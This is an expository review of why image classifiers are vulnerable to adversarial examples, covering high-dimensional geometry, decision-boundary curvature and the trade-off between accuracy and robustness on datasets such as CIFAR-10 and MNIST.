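On a unit sphere in n dimensions, the squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/n and a typical coordinate is about 1/√n in size. For n = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, that is 0.018. In high dimensions, each coordinate is approximately normally distributed with standard deviation 1/√n. So for the CIFAR-10 value of n, almost the whole surface lies within a few hundredths of the equator, whichever direction one calls "north". Mathematicians call this concentration of measure.

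Suppose that a classifier's errors form a cap around the north pole that covers 1% of the sphere. On a normal curve, the top 1% begins 2.33 standard deviations above the average, so the cap begins at a height of

2.33/√3072 = 0.042.

A typical point lies near the equator, so it is only about 0.042 from an error, while two random points are about 1.41 apart. Reducing the error rate to 0.1% moves the edge of the cap to only 3.09/√3072, or about 0.056, from the equator. Moving it to 0.1 would require an error rate of about one in 70 million.

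No arrangement of the errors is better than a cap, which has the fewest points within any given distance of it among all sets of the same measure. This follows from the isoperimetric inequality for spheres, which *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) also applies to this problem. A cap has the shortest edge of any such set, much as a disc has the shortest edge of any flat shape with the same area. Widening a set by a thin layer adds an area of roughly its edge length times the thickness of the layer, so a cap gains the least. The widened cap is still a cap, so the same is true of the next layer. Errors in many small patches have much more edge in total, so widening them covers the rest of the sphere sooner.

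For a classifier with accuracy p on the sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. The bound holds for any classifier with a nonzero error rate, provided the data are spread evenly over the sphere. The distances are measured on a unit sphere, so they aren't comparable with limits on pixel changes, and the bound doesn't show whether real images behave like the sphere.

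The same geometry applies to the classifier's boundary, whatever the true labels are. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) starts from the fact that in high dimensions, almost all of a sphere lies within a short distance of any region that covers half of it. In 3,072 dimensions, at least 99.7% of the sphere is within 0.05 of such a region. So if a classifier gives a label to at most half of the sphere, almost every point with that label is very close to a point with a different one.

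Gilmer and colleagues tested their bound on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3 and different labels. A network with two hidden layers made no errors on 20 million random test points after training on 50 million. An attack that stayed on the inner sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. They also trained 60 networks of three designs on samples of different sizes. When the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance to an error was close to the largest possible for that rate.

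A simpler network shows how such rare errors arise. Its boundary is an ellipsoid,

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1,

where the z's are the coordinates of the input after a rotation. The classifier is perfect if every α lies between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. Suppose that α₁ is 1.2. At the point of the inner sphere where z₁ = 1, the sum is 1.2, so the network mistakes the point for one on the outer sphere. But at a random point z₁² is only about 1/500, so the wrong coefficient hardly affects the sum. After training on a million examples, most of the network's 500 coefficients were outside the allowed range, but it still made no errors on 20 million random points. With 50 million examples, all the coefficients were in range and the adversarial examples disappeared.

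A simple rule classifies these spheres perfectly and robustly. It assigns an input to the inner sphere if its length is below 1.15, which leaves a margin of 0.15 for both spheres. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that learns a nearly perfect robust classifier for this problem from examples. The sphere theorem therefore shows only that if a classifier makes some errors on the sphere, those errors must be close to most inputs.

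### Many small changes that add up

The linear argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* concerns the score function and doesn't require any errors on natural inputs. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, w·x. The single-step attack changes each pixel by ε according to the sign of its weight, so every change moves the score in the same direction, and the total change is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. With 3,072 weights of size 1 and ε = 8/255, the score moves by 3,072 × 0.0314, or about 96. The total grows in proportion to the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

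With random signs, most of the changes cancel out, so the score typically moves only ε√3072, or about 1.7. The aligned and random perturbations have the same size in both ℓ∞ and ℓ2, but the aligned one moves the score 55 times as far.

Whether a movement of 96 is large depends on the usual size of the scores. Suppose the pixels vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.25 and the boundary passes through the average image. A typical score is then 0.25 × √3072, or about 14, so changing each pixel by about 1.2/255 in the worst direction would be enough to cross the boundary. The ℓ2 margin is 14/√3072, or about 0.25, which is the standard deviation of a single pixel. The sphere example is closely related, because any one direction there also accounts for only a small part of a typical point's length.

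The argument doesn't apply to every linear classifier, because real pixels aren't independent and a classifier whose weights follow the main variations in the images can have much larger scores and margins. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) requires |w·x| to be much smaller than the length of w. The change to the input must also preserve the true label. If the true boundary is also linear, this is possible when the true boundary is further from the input than the classifier's boundary, or when the two boundaries face in clearly different directions.

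The argument does describe some real classifiers well. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%. A single step along the signs of its weights, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25, raised this to 99%. The perturbation is large, but people can still read the digits.

Deep networks are nonlinear, but many of their components behave linearly over wide ranges, which makes the networks easier to train. If this linearity explains their fragility, errors should fill broad regions. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested this by moving an image steadily in the direction given by the signs of the gradient, and the wrong labels persisted over long stretches. The paper concluded that errors occupy continuous regions rather than being scattered through space like the rational numbers among the reals, which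 is roughly how errors are arranged in the analysis by Belkin and colleagues. Broad regions also help explain why networks trained on different data fail on the same constructed images, since isolated pockets around different mislabelled examples wouldn't coincide.

### Why random noise misses the errors

Random noise is a poor test for nearby errors, even when they lie just behind a broad, flat boundary. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved that the probability that noise of a fixed size relative to the margin crosses a flat boundary falls exponentially with the dimension. The theorem concerns a single input, so it needs no assumption about the data distribution.

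The reason is again concentration of measure. Random noise twice as long as the margin can cross the boundary only if at least half its length is in the direction that leads straight to the boundary. In 3,072 dimensions, random noise typically has less than 2% of its length in any given direction, and the probability of reaching 50% is below 10⁻¹⁹⁰. Noise ten times as long as the margin needs only 10% of its length in the right direction, but the probability of that is still about one in 70 million.

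Sutton and colleagues measured the effect in networks trained on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. Their attack succeeded on about 90% of the test images. They then applied 2,000 random changes to each of these images, none longer than a set multiple of the successful attack. When the limit was twice the attack's length, at least one of the 2,000 changes caused an error on 0.17% of the images. The share rose to 2.6% at five times the length and 41% at ten times.

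The 41% figure is far higher than a flat boundary would predict. If each change had a one in 70 million chance of success, at least one of 2,000 changes should succeed on only about 0.003% of images. One possible explanation is that the attack didn't find the shortest route to the boundary. If the true margin were about 60% of the length found, a flat boundary would give roughly 41%. Another possibility is that the boundary bends towards the image or surrounds it on several sides. On ImageNet, where an image has about 150,000 values, noise ten times the length of the attack made a standard network err on only 2.5% of vulnerable images.

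Training on random noise is ineffective for the same reason. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports that a network with ordinary training misclassified 89.4% of MNIST digits altered by a single-step attack. Adding ε or −ε to each pixel at random during training gave an error rate of 86.2%, and drawing each change uniformly from between −ε and ε gave 90.4%. Training on attacked images reduced the error rate under the same attack to 17.9%.

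### Are test error and fragility one problem?

Gilmer and colleagues concluded that, on their concentric spheres, the only way to make a classifier much more robust is to reduce its test error. This may not be true of all data, because the distance to the nearest error depends on the shape of the error region as well as its size. In the unit square, moving the same total area of error from a million discs into one raised the average distance a thousandfold. If the conclusion did hold for all data, more accurate classifiers would become robust without any special effort.

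The sphere theorem already accounts for this objection because it covers error regions of every possible shape. Even the best shape is close to most points. Shape still makes some difference on the sphere, though. The two-layer network made no errors in 10 million samples from the inner sphere, so the bound would have allowed an average distance to the nearest error of at least about 0.22, while the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18.

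For other data, the best shape for the error region can be much better. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a large, distant error region in MNIST by cutting the space of images with a plane and counting everything on one side as an error. The choice of plane matters because MNIST images vary far more in some directions than in others, whereas every direction on the sphere is equivalent. They compared two such hypothetical regions with the errors of two trained networks.

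| Errors on MNIST | Share of images | Average ℓ2 distance to an error |
|---|---|---|
| Beyond a plane across the direction of greatest variation | 1% | 6.59 |
| Beyond a plane across a direction of little variation | 0.01% | 0.084 |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 0.7% | 1.3 |
| Adversarially trained network | 1.4% | 5.0 |

The second region contains a hundredth as many images as the first, but it is almost 80 times closer to a typical image. The trained networks also contradict the idea that having errors and having them nearby are a single problem. The adversarially trained network made twice as many errors as the ordinary one, but its errors were nearly four times as far away. The true distance to its errors is probably somewhat smaller, since an attack can miss the nearest error, but Gilmer and colleagues note that outside attempts to refute its robustness had failed. On MNIST, then,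 the ordinary network's error rate doesn't require its errors to be as close as 1.3.

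## What do the boundaries of trained networks look like?

An ordinary network's errors may lie very close to the images because the boundary runs too near them, or because it is rough, with folds and spikes that reach towards them. Measurements on trained networks can partly distinguish between these two causes. Here, a "smooth" boundary is one with low curvature.

### How to measure a surface in 3,071 dimensions

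The boundary of a CIFAR-10 classifier is a 3,071-dimensional surface in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Even a grid with two points per axis would have about 10⁹²⁵ points, so nobody can map the whole surface. Researchers study it around individual images instead.

An attack first searches for the shortest change to an image that alters its label. The changed image lies on the boundary, and the length of the change is an upper estimate of the margin. Each later search starts from the same original image but allows only changes at right angles to all the earlier ones. This gives a list of perpendicular directions in which the boundary is close, with distances that generally increase down the list.

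To measure curvature at a boundary point z, let F be the score for the correct label minus the score for the label on the other side, so that F = 0 on the boundary. For a direction v of length 1 that runs along the surface, the curvature is

κ(v) = vᵀHv / ‖∇F(z)‖,

where ∇F is the gradient of F and H is the matrix of its second derivatives at z. The numerator is the rate at which the slope of F changes in direction v. Dividing by the steepness of F turns a change in the score into a distance, so multiplying all the scores by a constant has no effect on the curvature. For a sphere of radius r, take F(x) = ‖x‖² − r². H is then twice the identity matrix and the gradient has length 2r, so the curvature is 1/r in every direction, as it should be.

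A surface can bend in one direction and be straight in another, like the side of a cylinder. The principal curvatures measure how much it bends in each of 3,071 perpendicular directions along the surface, starting with the direction of greatest curvature. The scores of a ReLU network are piecewise linear, so H is zero almost everywhere and all the bending is in the creases between the pieces. Researchers therefore either use smooth units or estimate H by comparing gradients at points a small distance apart.

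### Connected regions with mostly flat boundaries

In an early study of these surfaces, *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) asked whether all the inputs with a given label form one region or many scattered ones. Their algorithm first tries a straight path between two inputs with the same label. If the path leaves the region, the algorithm makes a small change to the midpoint to move it back inside, then repeats the process on each half.

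They tried this on CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier, with 1,000 pairs in each of three settings, and always found a path. In one setting, both inputs were ordinary images. In another, one of the two was a picture of something else that an attack had altered to receive the same label, and in the third, it was random noise altered for the same purpose. So real pumas and noise that the network mistakes for a puma seem to belong to a single region. But the regions aren't convex. A straight blend of two images with the same label kept that label about 80% of the time, while a random blend of five or more usually lost it.

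A connected region can still have holes, as a ring does. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, looked for holes by joining four images with the same label into a loop and stretching a surface across it. They divided the surface into small patches and moved any corner with the wrong label back into the region. This worked for all 6,000 loops they tried, in six ImageNet classifiers, without finding a hole. They also tested the procedure on an artificial region with a known hole. It detected the hole when the radius was at least half a brightness step per pixel, the procedure's resolution limit, but missed smaller holes, so trained networks may still have those.

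Training appears to make the regions simpler. Swaminathan and Akgün filled all 2,000 loops in trained CIFAR-100 networks, but only 877 of 1,520 in networks with random weights. The comparison isn't exact, because they had to adjust the scores of the random networks, which otherwise gave almost every image the same label.

Fawzi and colleagues also measured curvature in two small CIFAR-10 networks, at the boundary points nearest to 1,000 images. Most of the principal curvatures were close to zero. The boundary curved strongly in only a few directions, many of which were common to different images. From 100 training images, the researchers extracted 200 of these shared directions. The space they span contained 60% to 64% of the length of adversarial changes, 25% of the length of random noise, and about 10% of the length of the difference between two images. Noise confined to the 200 directions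 also caused many more errors than noise confined to the other directions.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that a boundary with limited curvature withstands random noise, much as the flat boundary in the theorem by Sutton and colleagues does.

### Fifty directions around each image

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, followed the boundary in many directions from each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten per class. They capped the search at 50 perpendicular directions per image, and it reached the cap for every image. They compared two ResNet-50 networks, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training, in which the network learns from images attacked during training, here with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

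This result means that the boundary must bend around the image, unless the search often missed the shortest route by a wide margin. The shortest route to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it, and any direction perpendicular to that route runs parallel to the boundary and never reaches it, so one flat boundary could give only one direction. CIFAR-10 has nine other labels, so nine flat boundaries could give at most nine directions.

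Paiton and colleagues report the accuracy after a step of fixed length in each of the first ten directions. Comparing this with the clean accuracy gives the share of images that cross the boundary.

| Network | ℓ2 step | 1st direction | 5th direction | 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.25 | 98% | 92% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 2 | 97% | 85% | 81% |
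| MNIST, ordinary training | 2 | 98% | 15% | 5% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 4 | 99% | 33% | 19% |

For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the boundary is nearly as close in the tenth direction as in the first. The distance grows slowly and smoothly up to the fiftieth direction, where the changes to the image are still hard to see. The adversarially trained network has a similar pattern, but the distances are much larger, and the changes are visible from about the twentieth direction. A larger network design gave similar results.

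The MNIST results in the table seem inconsistent with this, although Paiton and colleagues describe them as largely consistent. The boundary around a digit seems to be close in only a handful of directions. A step that takes 98% of digits across the boundary in the first direction takes only 15% across in the fifth. The search also found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of the digits. The researchers think this is because most MNIST pixels are close to the limits of the allowed range, which restricts how they can change.

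For each CIFAR-10 image, Paiton and colleagues tried 100 random mixtures of the 50 perpendicular search directions and found that the distance to the boundary varied little from one mixture to the next. This counts against the idea that adversarial examples sit in rare, isolated pockets. If a pocket is small compared with its distance from the image, only a narrow cone of directions leads to it. Each of the 50 searches would have to find a different pocket, and a random mixture of their directions would almost certainly miss them all.

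They counted only crossings within the allowed range of pixel values. For the ordinary network, as few as 40% of the mixtures had such a crossing, so the true average distance is probably larger than reported. But even 40% is far more than narrow cones could account for. Small pockets may still exist elsewhere, for instance around mislabelled training images, but they aren't needed to explain the nearest errors.

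A boundary that bends round the image may also explain a puzzle in the experiments by Sutton and colleagues, where long random noise caused errors far more often than a flat boundary would allow. When noise is ten times as long as the margin, the part of it inside any given 50-dimensional subspace has a length of about

10 × √(50/3072) = 1.3 margins.

If the boundary is nearly as close throughout that subspace as at its nearest point, this would sometimes be enough to cross it.

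Paiton and colleagues also measured curvature for 50 of the images, at the crossings in the first ten directions, using networks with smooth units. The boundary was much more curved within the subspaces the attack had found than within random ones. It was also more curved next to adversarial examples than at points between two test images. Adversarial training flattened it in both places, and more so close to the images. The type of training mattered more than the network's design or its clean accuracy. Since adversarial training both increases the margin and reduces the curvature, these measurements can't show whether flattening the boundary is what makes a network robust.

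### Were the earlier curvature estimates wrong?

Paiton and colleagues argue that earlier formulas for the curvature of a boundary are incorrect. Those formulas use a matrix P = I − ggᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and g is the gradient of F, to remove the part of H perpendicular to the surface. They take the eigenvalues of PHP/‖∇F‖ as the principal curvatures. But P removes exactly that part only if g has length 1, and some published versions, including the one in the 2017 paper by Fawzi and colleagues, don't scale g to length 1.

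The researchers tested the formulas on spheres of radius r, where every principal curvature should be 1/r. In the worst case, the unscaled formula had an average error of about 150,000. If the earlier researchers' code also left out the scaling, their numbers are unreliable.

Paiton and colleagues also reject the version with a scaled gradient, but this criticism goes too far. That version gives n values for a surface that has only n − 1 principal curvatures, and the extra value is always zero. In the sphere test, its average error is 1/(nr), exactly what one extra zero among otherwise correct values would cause. With 3,072 dimensions, an extra zero makes no practical difference. So the boundary could well be mostly flat, as early work suggested, and the low curvature that Paiton and colleagues found in random subspaces also suggests this.

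Their printed formula also appears to contain an error. One of its terms treats the two coordinates in a mixed second derivative differently, although the result should be symmetric. The sphere test can't detect this, because all the mixed second derivatives of ‖x‖² are zero. The error affects their results only if it is also in their code.

### The area of the boundary

A wrinkled surface has a larger area than a flat one across the same region, so area can also measure roughness. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, estimate the boundary's area by sampling random points and using a quick attack to count how many are within a small distance t of the boundary. All the points within that distance form a layer of thickness 2t, whose volume is about 2t times the boundary's area.

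One study compared networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The networks differed in their rate of dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training. Among convolutional networks, which are suited to images, the more accurate ones had boundaries with less area. The relationship was less consistent for fully connected networks.

This is evidence about clean accuracy, not robust accuracy. Close to the data, the measure also depends on the boundary's location as well as its roughness. The share of images within t of the boundary equals the share that a change of size t can push across it, so even a perfectly flat boundary scores badly if it runs through a dense cluster of images.

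Persistent homology measures the shape of a set from sample points. It grows a ball around each point and records the radii at which gaps and holes appear and close. In thousands of dimensions, most pairs of random points are almost equally far apart, so these radii differ little. Burfitt and colleagues argue that this is why the method generally fails to measure high-dimensional boundaries meaningfully.

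### Noise that a network takes for a cat

Measurements near photographs leave out most of the input space. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a label with more than 90% confidence. To sample this set, they started from an image of uniform random noise and adjusted its pixels by gradient ascent on the label's probability until that probability passed 90%. They repeated this for up to a million noise images.

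They measure how widely the samples spread with the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²),

where D is the number of dimensions and the λ's are the variances of the samples along their principal axes. If all the variances are equal, the ratio is D, and if only one is above zero, it is 1. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18, or 2, because one direction dominates the other two.

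For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for photographs of a single class. Another estimate, based on each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, was at least 500 for the network's samples and about 20 for the photographs.

The contrast was similar for larger images. For an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the participation ratio was above 130,000 out of 150,528, while photographs again had a ratio of about 20. Salvatore and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. Its ratio was above 135,000, whether the text was "a photo of a bedroom" or a meaningless string of letters. All the samples looked like noise. But the threshold in this test was a similarity score of 0.6, and photographs typically score only about 0.3 on simple descriptions, so the set they measured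 leaves out typical photographs of the thing described.

The researchers propose that fragility comes from this spread, because a set that extends in nearly every direction must be close to every image. To illustrate this, they model the set as a solid ellipsoid of d dimensions placed at random in the space of images. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is then about

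(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The squared difference between two random pixel values averages 1/6, and the first term adds this up over the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no width. In the other d directions, a random image is typically √(d/6) from the centre, and only the distance beyond R counts.

With D = 3,072 and d = 10, the squared distance is about 510. In the researchers' calculations, it falls to about 50 when the ellipsoid has all 3,072 dimensions. That result depends on the ellipsoid's size as well as its dimension. The researchers chose radii between 6 and 30, based on an estimate of the real set's volume, whereas a ball of radius 1 with all 3,072 dimensions would still be at a squared distance of (22.6 − 1)², or about 468. The model can't explain how thin real margins are, because a squared distance of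 50 is a distance of about 7, while a step of 0.25 takes nearly every CIFAR-10 image across an ordinary network's boundary.

Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from the RobustBench leaderboard. The more robust networks had lower participation ratios, and the noise had to move further before they gave it a confident label. Even the most robust ones had an average ratio of about 250, far above that of photographs. The ratio was lower for some classes, whose samples began to resemble the right animal. In one of these networks, the ratio for deer was 80 and the samples were recognisable as deer. ImageNet networks showed the same trend.

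### What sampling from noise can show

These experiments show that almost any image of random noise is very close to one that an ordinary network confidently classifies as a cat. This goes well beyond showing that photographs have thin margins. The participation ratio adds less than it seems to, because the samples start as noise that is already spread evenly in all directions. A million unadjusted images of uniform noise would have a measured ratio of about 3,063, so a ratio of 3,060 mainly shows that the samples hardly moved.

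The ratio also doesn't measure how much of the space the set fills. Points spread evenly along the 3,072 coordinate axes would have a ratio of 3,072, although the axes are lines and have no volume. And gradient ascent doesn't sample the set evenly, because it stops soon after entering it. We therefore learn little from the samples about the parts of the set far from the starting noise, which may include the photographs.

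In the strict mathematical sense, each of these sets has all 3,072 dimensions, even for the most robust network. The network's confidence is continuous, so if it is above 90% for some image, it stays above 90% after any small enough change in any direction. The same goes for people, who still recognise a cat in a photograph with a little static added. Photographs have a low ratio because they differ mostly in a few broad patterns of light and colour, but they are only a sample of the images that people would accept as cats, and nobody has measured the full set.

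The comparison of 18 networks is more informative, but its two results aren't independent, because both come from the same gradient ascent. If the confident set is far from the noise, the samples have to move further and take on common patterns, which lowers the participation ratio. The correlation could therefore reflect distance alone. For trucks, Salvatore and colleagues repeated the distance measurement starting from photographs of other classes. The distances were slightly shorter and the networks ranked similarly, so the results for noise seem relevant to real images.

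### Wrong place or wrong shape?

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note that the shortest attack on an image depends only on the distance to the boundary, not on the boundary's shape. According to figures from Paiton and colleagues, an ℓ2 step of 0.25 in the most dangerous direction moves 98% of images across the boundary of the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, but only 12% across the boundary of the adversarially trained one.

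The boundary's curvature determines in how many other directions a small change to an image can cross it. Suppose the boundary is 0.1 from an image at its nearest point and 0.2 away in a perpendicular direction. A circular arc that fits both distances has a radius of 0.25. That is a tight bend in a space where two random images are about 22.6 apart, but the radius is larger than the 0.1 margin, so the surface curves around the image without a spike. The boundary seems to curve this way in at least several tens of directions on CIFAR-10, but in only a few on MNIST.

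Ordinary networks are therefore fragile mainly because of where their boundaries lie. Curvature gives an attacker more ways to cross a boundary, but these networks would be fragile even if their boundaries were perfectly flat at the same distance from the inputs.

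## Does a boundary exist that is both accurate and robust, and what does it cost to learn?

An ordinary network's decision boundary runs too close to natural images. It can be moved away from them only if the classes are far enough apart. On the standard image sets they seem to be, although some researchers have argued that classes are too close together and that an accurate classifier must therefore be vulnerable to small perturbations. Learning a boundary that is both accurate and robust can take far more data, a larger network or more computation than learning one that is only accurate. "Smooth" here describes the score function, whose Lipschitz constant must be small compared with the scores at the data points.

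### Classes that overlap

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that accuracy and robustness conflict in a simple artificial task. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. Each of many weak features is normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, the sign of any one of them matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But their average has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time.

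An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 can shift every weak feature by 2η towards the wrong label. The average of the weak features then has mean −0.03y, and its sign matches the label only 0.13% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack, as long as the budget is below 1.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with a clean error of δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ. The attack makes an input with a correct strong feature look exactly like a natural input of the other class with a wrong one. Only 5% of natural inputs have a wrong strong feature, so the classifier mislabels at most a fraction δ/0.05 = 20δ of them. It labels the attacked lookalikes correctly only where it makes those mistakes. The lookalikes make up 95% of attacked inputs, which gives 0.95 × 20δ = 19δ. Mistakes on the other natural inputs add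 much less robust accuracy, so they can't raise the limit. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

More data doesn't help, because the attack makes inputs from one class indistinguishable from inputs from the other. The result applies to images only if their classes overlap in a similar way. Some early measurements suggested that accuracy and robustness conflict in practice. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet networks and found that the more accurate ones were easier to attack. By its fitted formula, raising the accuracy from 70% to 80% roughly halves the ℓ∞ change an attack needs. But a comparison of existing networks can't show what the best possible boundary would achieve.

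### Classes that fill the space

The sphere theorem of Gilmer and colleagues applies to any classifier that makes some errors. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* contains a result for the cube of all possible images that doesn't require errors. Let U be the highest density of a class, relative to an even spread over the cube, and suppose the classifier gives that class's label to at most half of the cube. A random image from the class is then either misclassified or within an ℓ2 distance ε of a different label, with probability at least

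1 − U exp(−2πε²)/(2πε).

If the class is spread evenly, U is 1, and a change of length 1 is enough for 99.97% of its images. Two random points in the CIFAR-10 cube are about 22.6 apart, so this change is small.

Real classes are far from evenly spread. Suppose every pixel in a class's images is in the darker half of its range. The class then fits into 2⁻³⁰⁷² of the cube's volume, so U is at least 2³⁰⁷², and the formula gives no guarantee for changes shorter than about 18, though random images from this class may be only about 11 apart. Photographs are far more concentrated, because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike.

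High dimension alone doesn't make fragility unavoidable either. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* enlarges MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. Doubling the width and height multiplies the dimension by four, from 784 to 3,136, and doubles every ℓ2 distance between digits. The paper proves that the smallest change that defeats every classifier also exactly doubles, so it stays the same relative to those distances. In its experiments, adversarially trained networks followed this rule. CIFAR-10 has almost the same dimension as the enlarged digits, but networks trained on it were much more fragile. The paper attributes this partly to the greater variety of the photographs, which lowers U. It concludes that the question in its title is ill-posed, since the limit depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the measure of distance.

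The cube theorem also counts any change in a classifier's answer as an adversarial example, even if the new answer is correct. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) distinguishes results of this kind from results about a region where the answer is wrong. Suppose that images fill the cube evenly and that their true label depends only on whether the first pixel is brighter than 1/2. A classifier that applies this rule is perfect, yet an ℓ2 change of just over 0.5 can alter its answer on any image. The true label changes too, so the classifier has made no mistake. In this task, an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 is too small to cross the threshold for 94% of images.

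Results about wrong answers avoid this problem but need the classifier to make some errors. If its errors have probability α, its robust error is at least the probability of all points within ε of them. The lowest possible robust error therefore comes from the error region that keeps this probability smallest. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) developed a method to estimate this limit from real images. They searched for an error region with few images near it, using simple shapes such as everything outside a set of boxes. In most of the settings they tried on standard image sets, the best robust networks of the time had much higher robust error than the estimated limit. Concentration of measure therefore can't fully explain the networks' robust error. They add that finding a classifier whose errors fall in such a region might still be infeasible.

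A different assumption about images leads to another pessimistic result. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, suppose that a generator turns a list z of d independent standard normal numbers into an image, and that its Lipschitz constant is L. If no label covers more than half of the images, a change of length η is enough to alter the label of at least a share

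1 − √(π/2) exp(−η²/(2L²))

of them. With η = 2L, this is 83%. If the images are scaled to be as long as z on average, their typical length is about √d. For L = 1 and d = 10,000, a change of length 2 to an image of length 100 is then usually enough. With d = 100, the same change is a fifth of the image's length.

The theorem covers every way of classifying the images, including the way people do it. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if human vision withstands small changes to an image, no smooth generator with many dimensions can describe natural images. They also show that, under their assumptions, the most robust boundaries are flat in the space of z, though they may be strongly curved in the space of images.

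### The gap between image classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call a distribution r-separated if inputs with different true labels are always at least 2r apart. They computed the smallest ℓ∞ distance between any two images with different labels in each of four image sets, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (nine broad classes from ImageNet).

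| Image set | Closest two training images | Closest test and training images | Usual budget ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

For CIFAR-10, the smallest distance is 54 brightness steps and the budget is 8, so moving both images of the closest pair toward each other would cover at most 16 of the 54 steps. Every distance in the table is more than twice the budget.

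If a distribution really is r-separated, a classifier with perfect clean and robust accuracy exists for every budget below r. With two labels, let X₊ and X₋ be the sets of all natural inputs with each label, and let dist(x, X₊) be the distance from x to the nearest member of X₊. The score is

f(x) = (dist(x, X₋) − dist(x, X₊)) / 2r.

Its sign gives the label of the nearer set. If an input x in X₊ is moved by less than r to x′, then x′ is less than r from X₊, because x belongs to X₊. It is also more than r from X₋, because x is at least 2r from X₋. So x′ is still nearer to X₊ and has the same label as x.

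The score f is also smooth. Each of the two distances changes by at most 1 per unit of movement, so f has a Lipschitz constant L of at most 2/(2r), or 1/r. At every natural input x, one distance is zero and the other is at least 2r, so |f(x)| is at least 1. By the general guarantee, the distance from x to the boundary is at least |f(x)|/L, which is at least r. Yang and colleagues give a similar proof for any number of labels.

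This counters the earlier arguments where their assumptions fail. In the task by Tsipras and colleagues, the classes overlap, because the normally distributed features can take any value in either class and the strong feature is sometimes wrong. The task therefore isn't r-separated for any r above zero. If natural images have a gap between classes, a generator that produces only natural images can't be continuous. Gradually changing z from a value that gives a cat to one that gives a dog would make the image jump across the gap at some point. Fawzi and colleagues allow for such jumps, but their bound then applies only to changes larger than the jump.

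### How far a finite dataset can settle the matter

Yang and colleagues measured finite datasets, but their theorem concerns all natural inputs. Any finite collection of distinct images has some separation, and adding images can reduce it but never increase it. Separation is also fairly easy to achieve in ℓ∞ distance, because two images that differ by 54 steps in a single value count as 54 steps apart.

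Two of the datasets are separated only if one ignores a few images. In SVHN, one picture appears twice, labelled once as 1 and once as 5, and a mislabelled image is very close to another. Yang and colleagues removed three of the 73,257 training examples to get the distance in the table. In Restricted ImageNet, three pictures appear twice, labelled once as a cat and once as a dog, and two other examples are very noisy. With the duplicates included, the smallest distance is zero, and no classifier can match the labels of both copies. These look like labelling mistakes and are too rare to affect accuracy much.

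None of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images is within 0.062, twice the budget, of a training image with a different label. If the test images are a random sample, one can be 95% confident that at most about 0.03% of new images are that close to a training image with a different label. It's less clear how close two new images might be to each other in a much larger collection.

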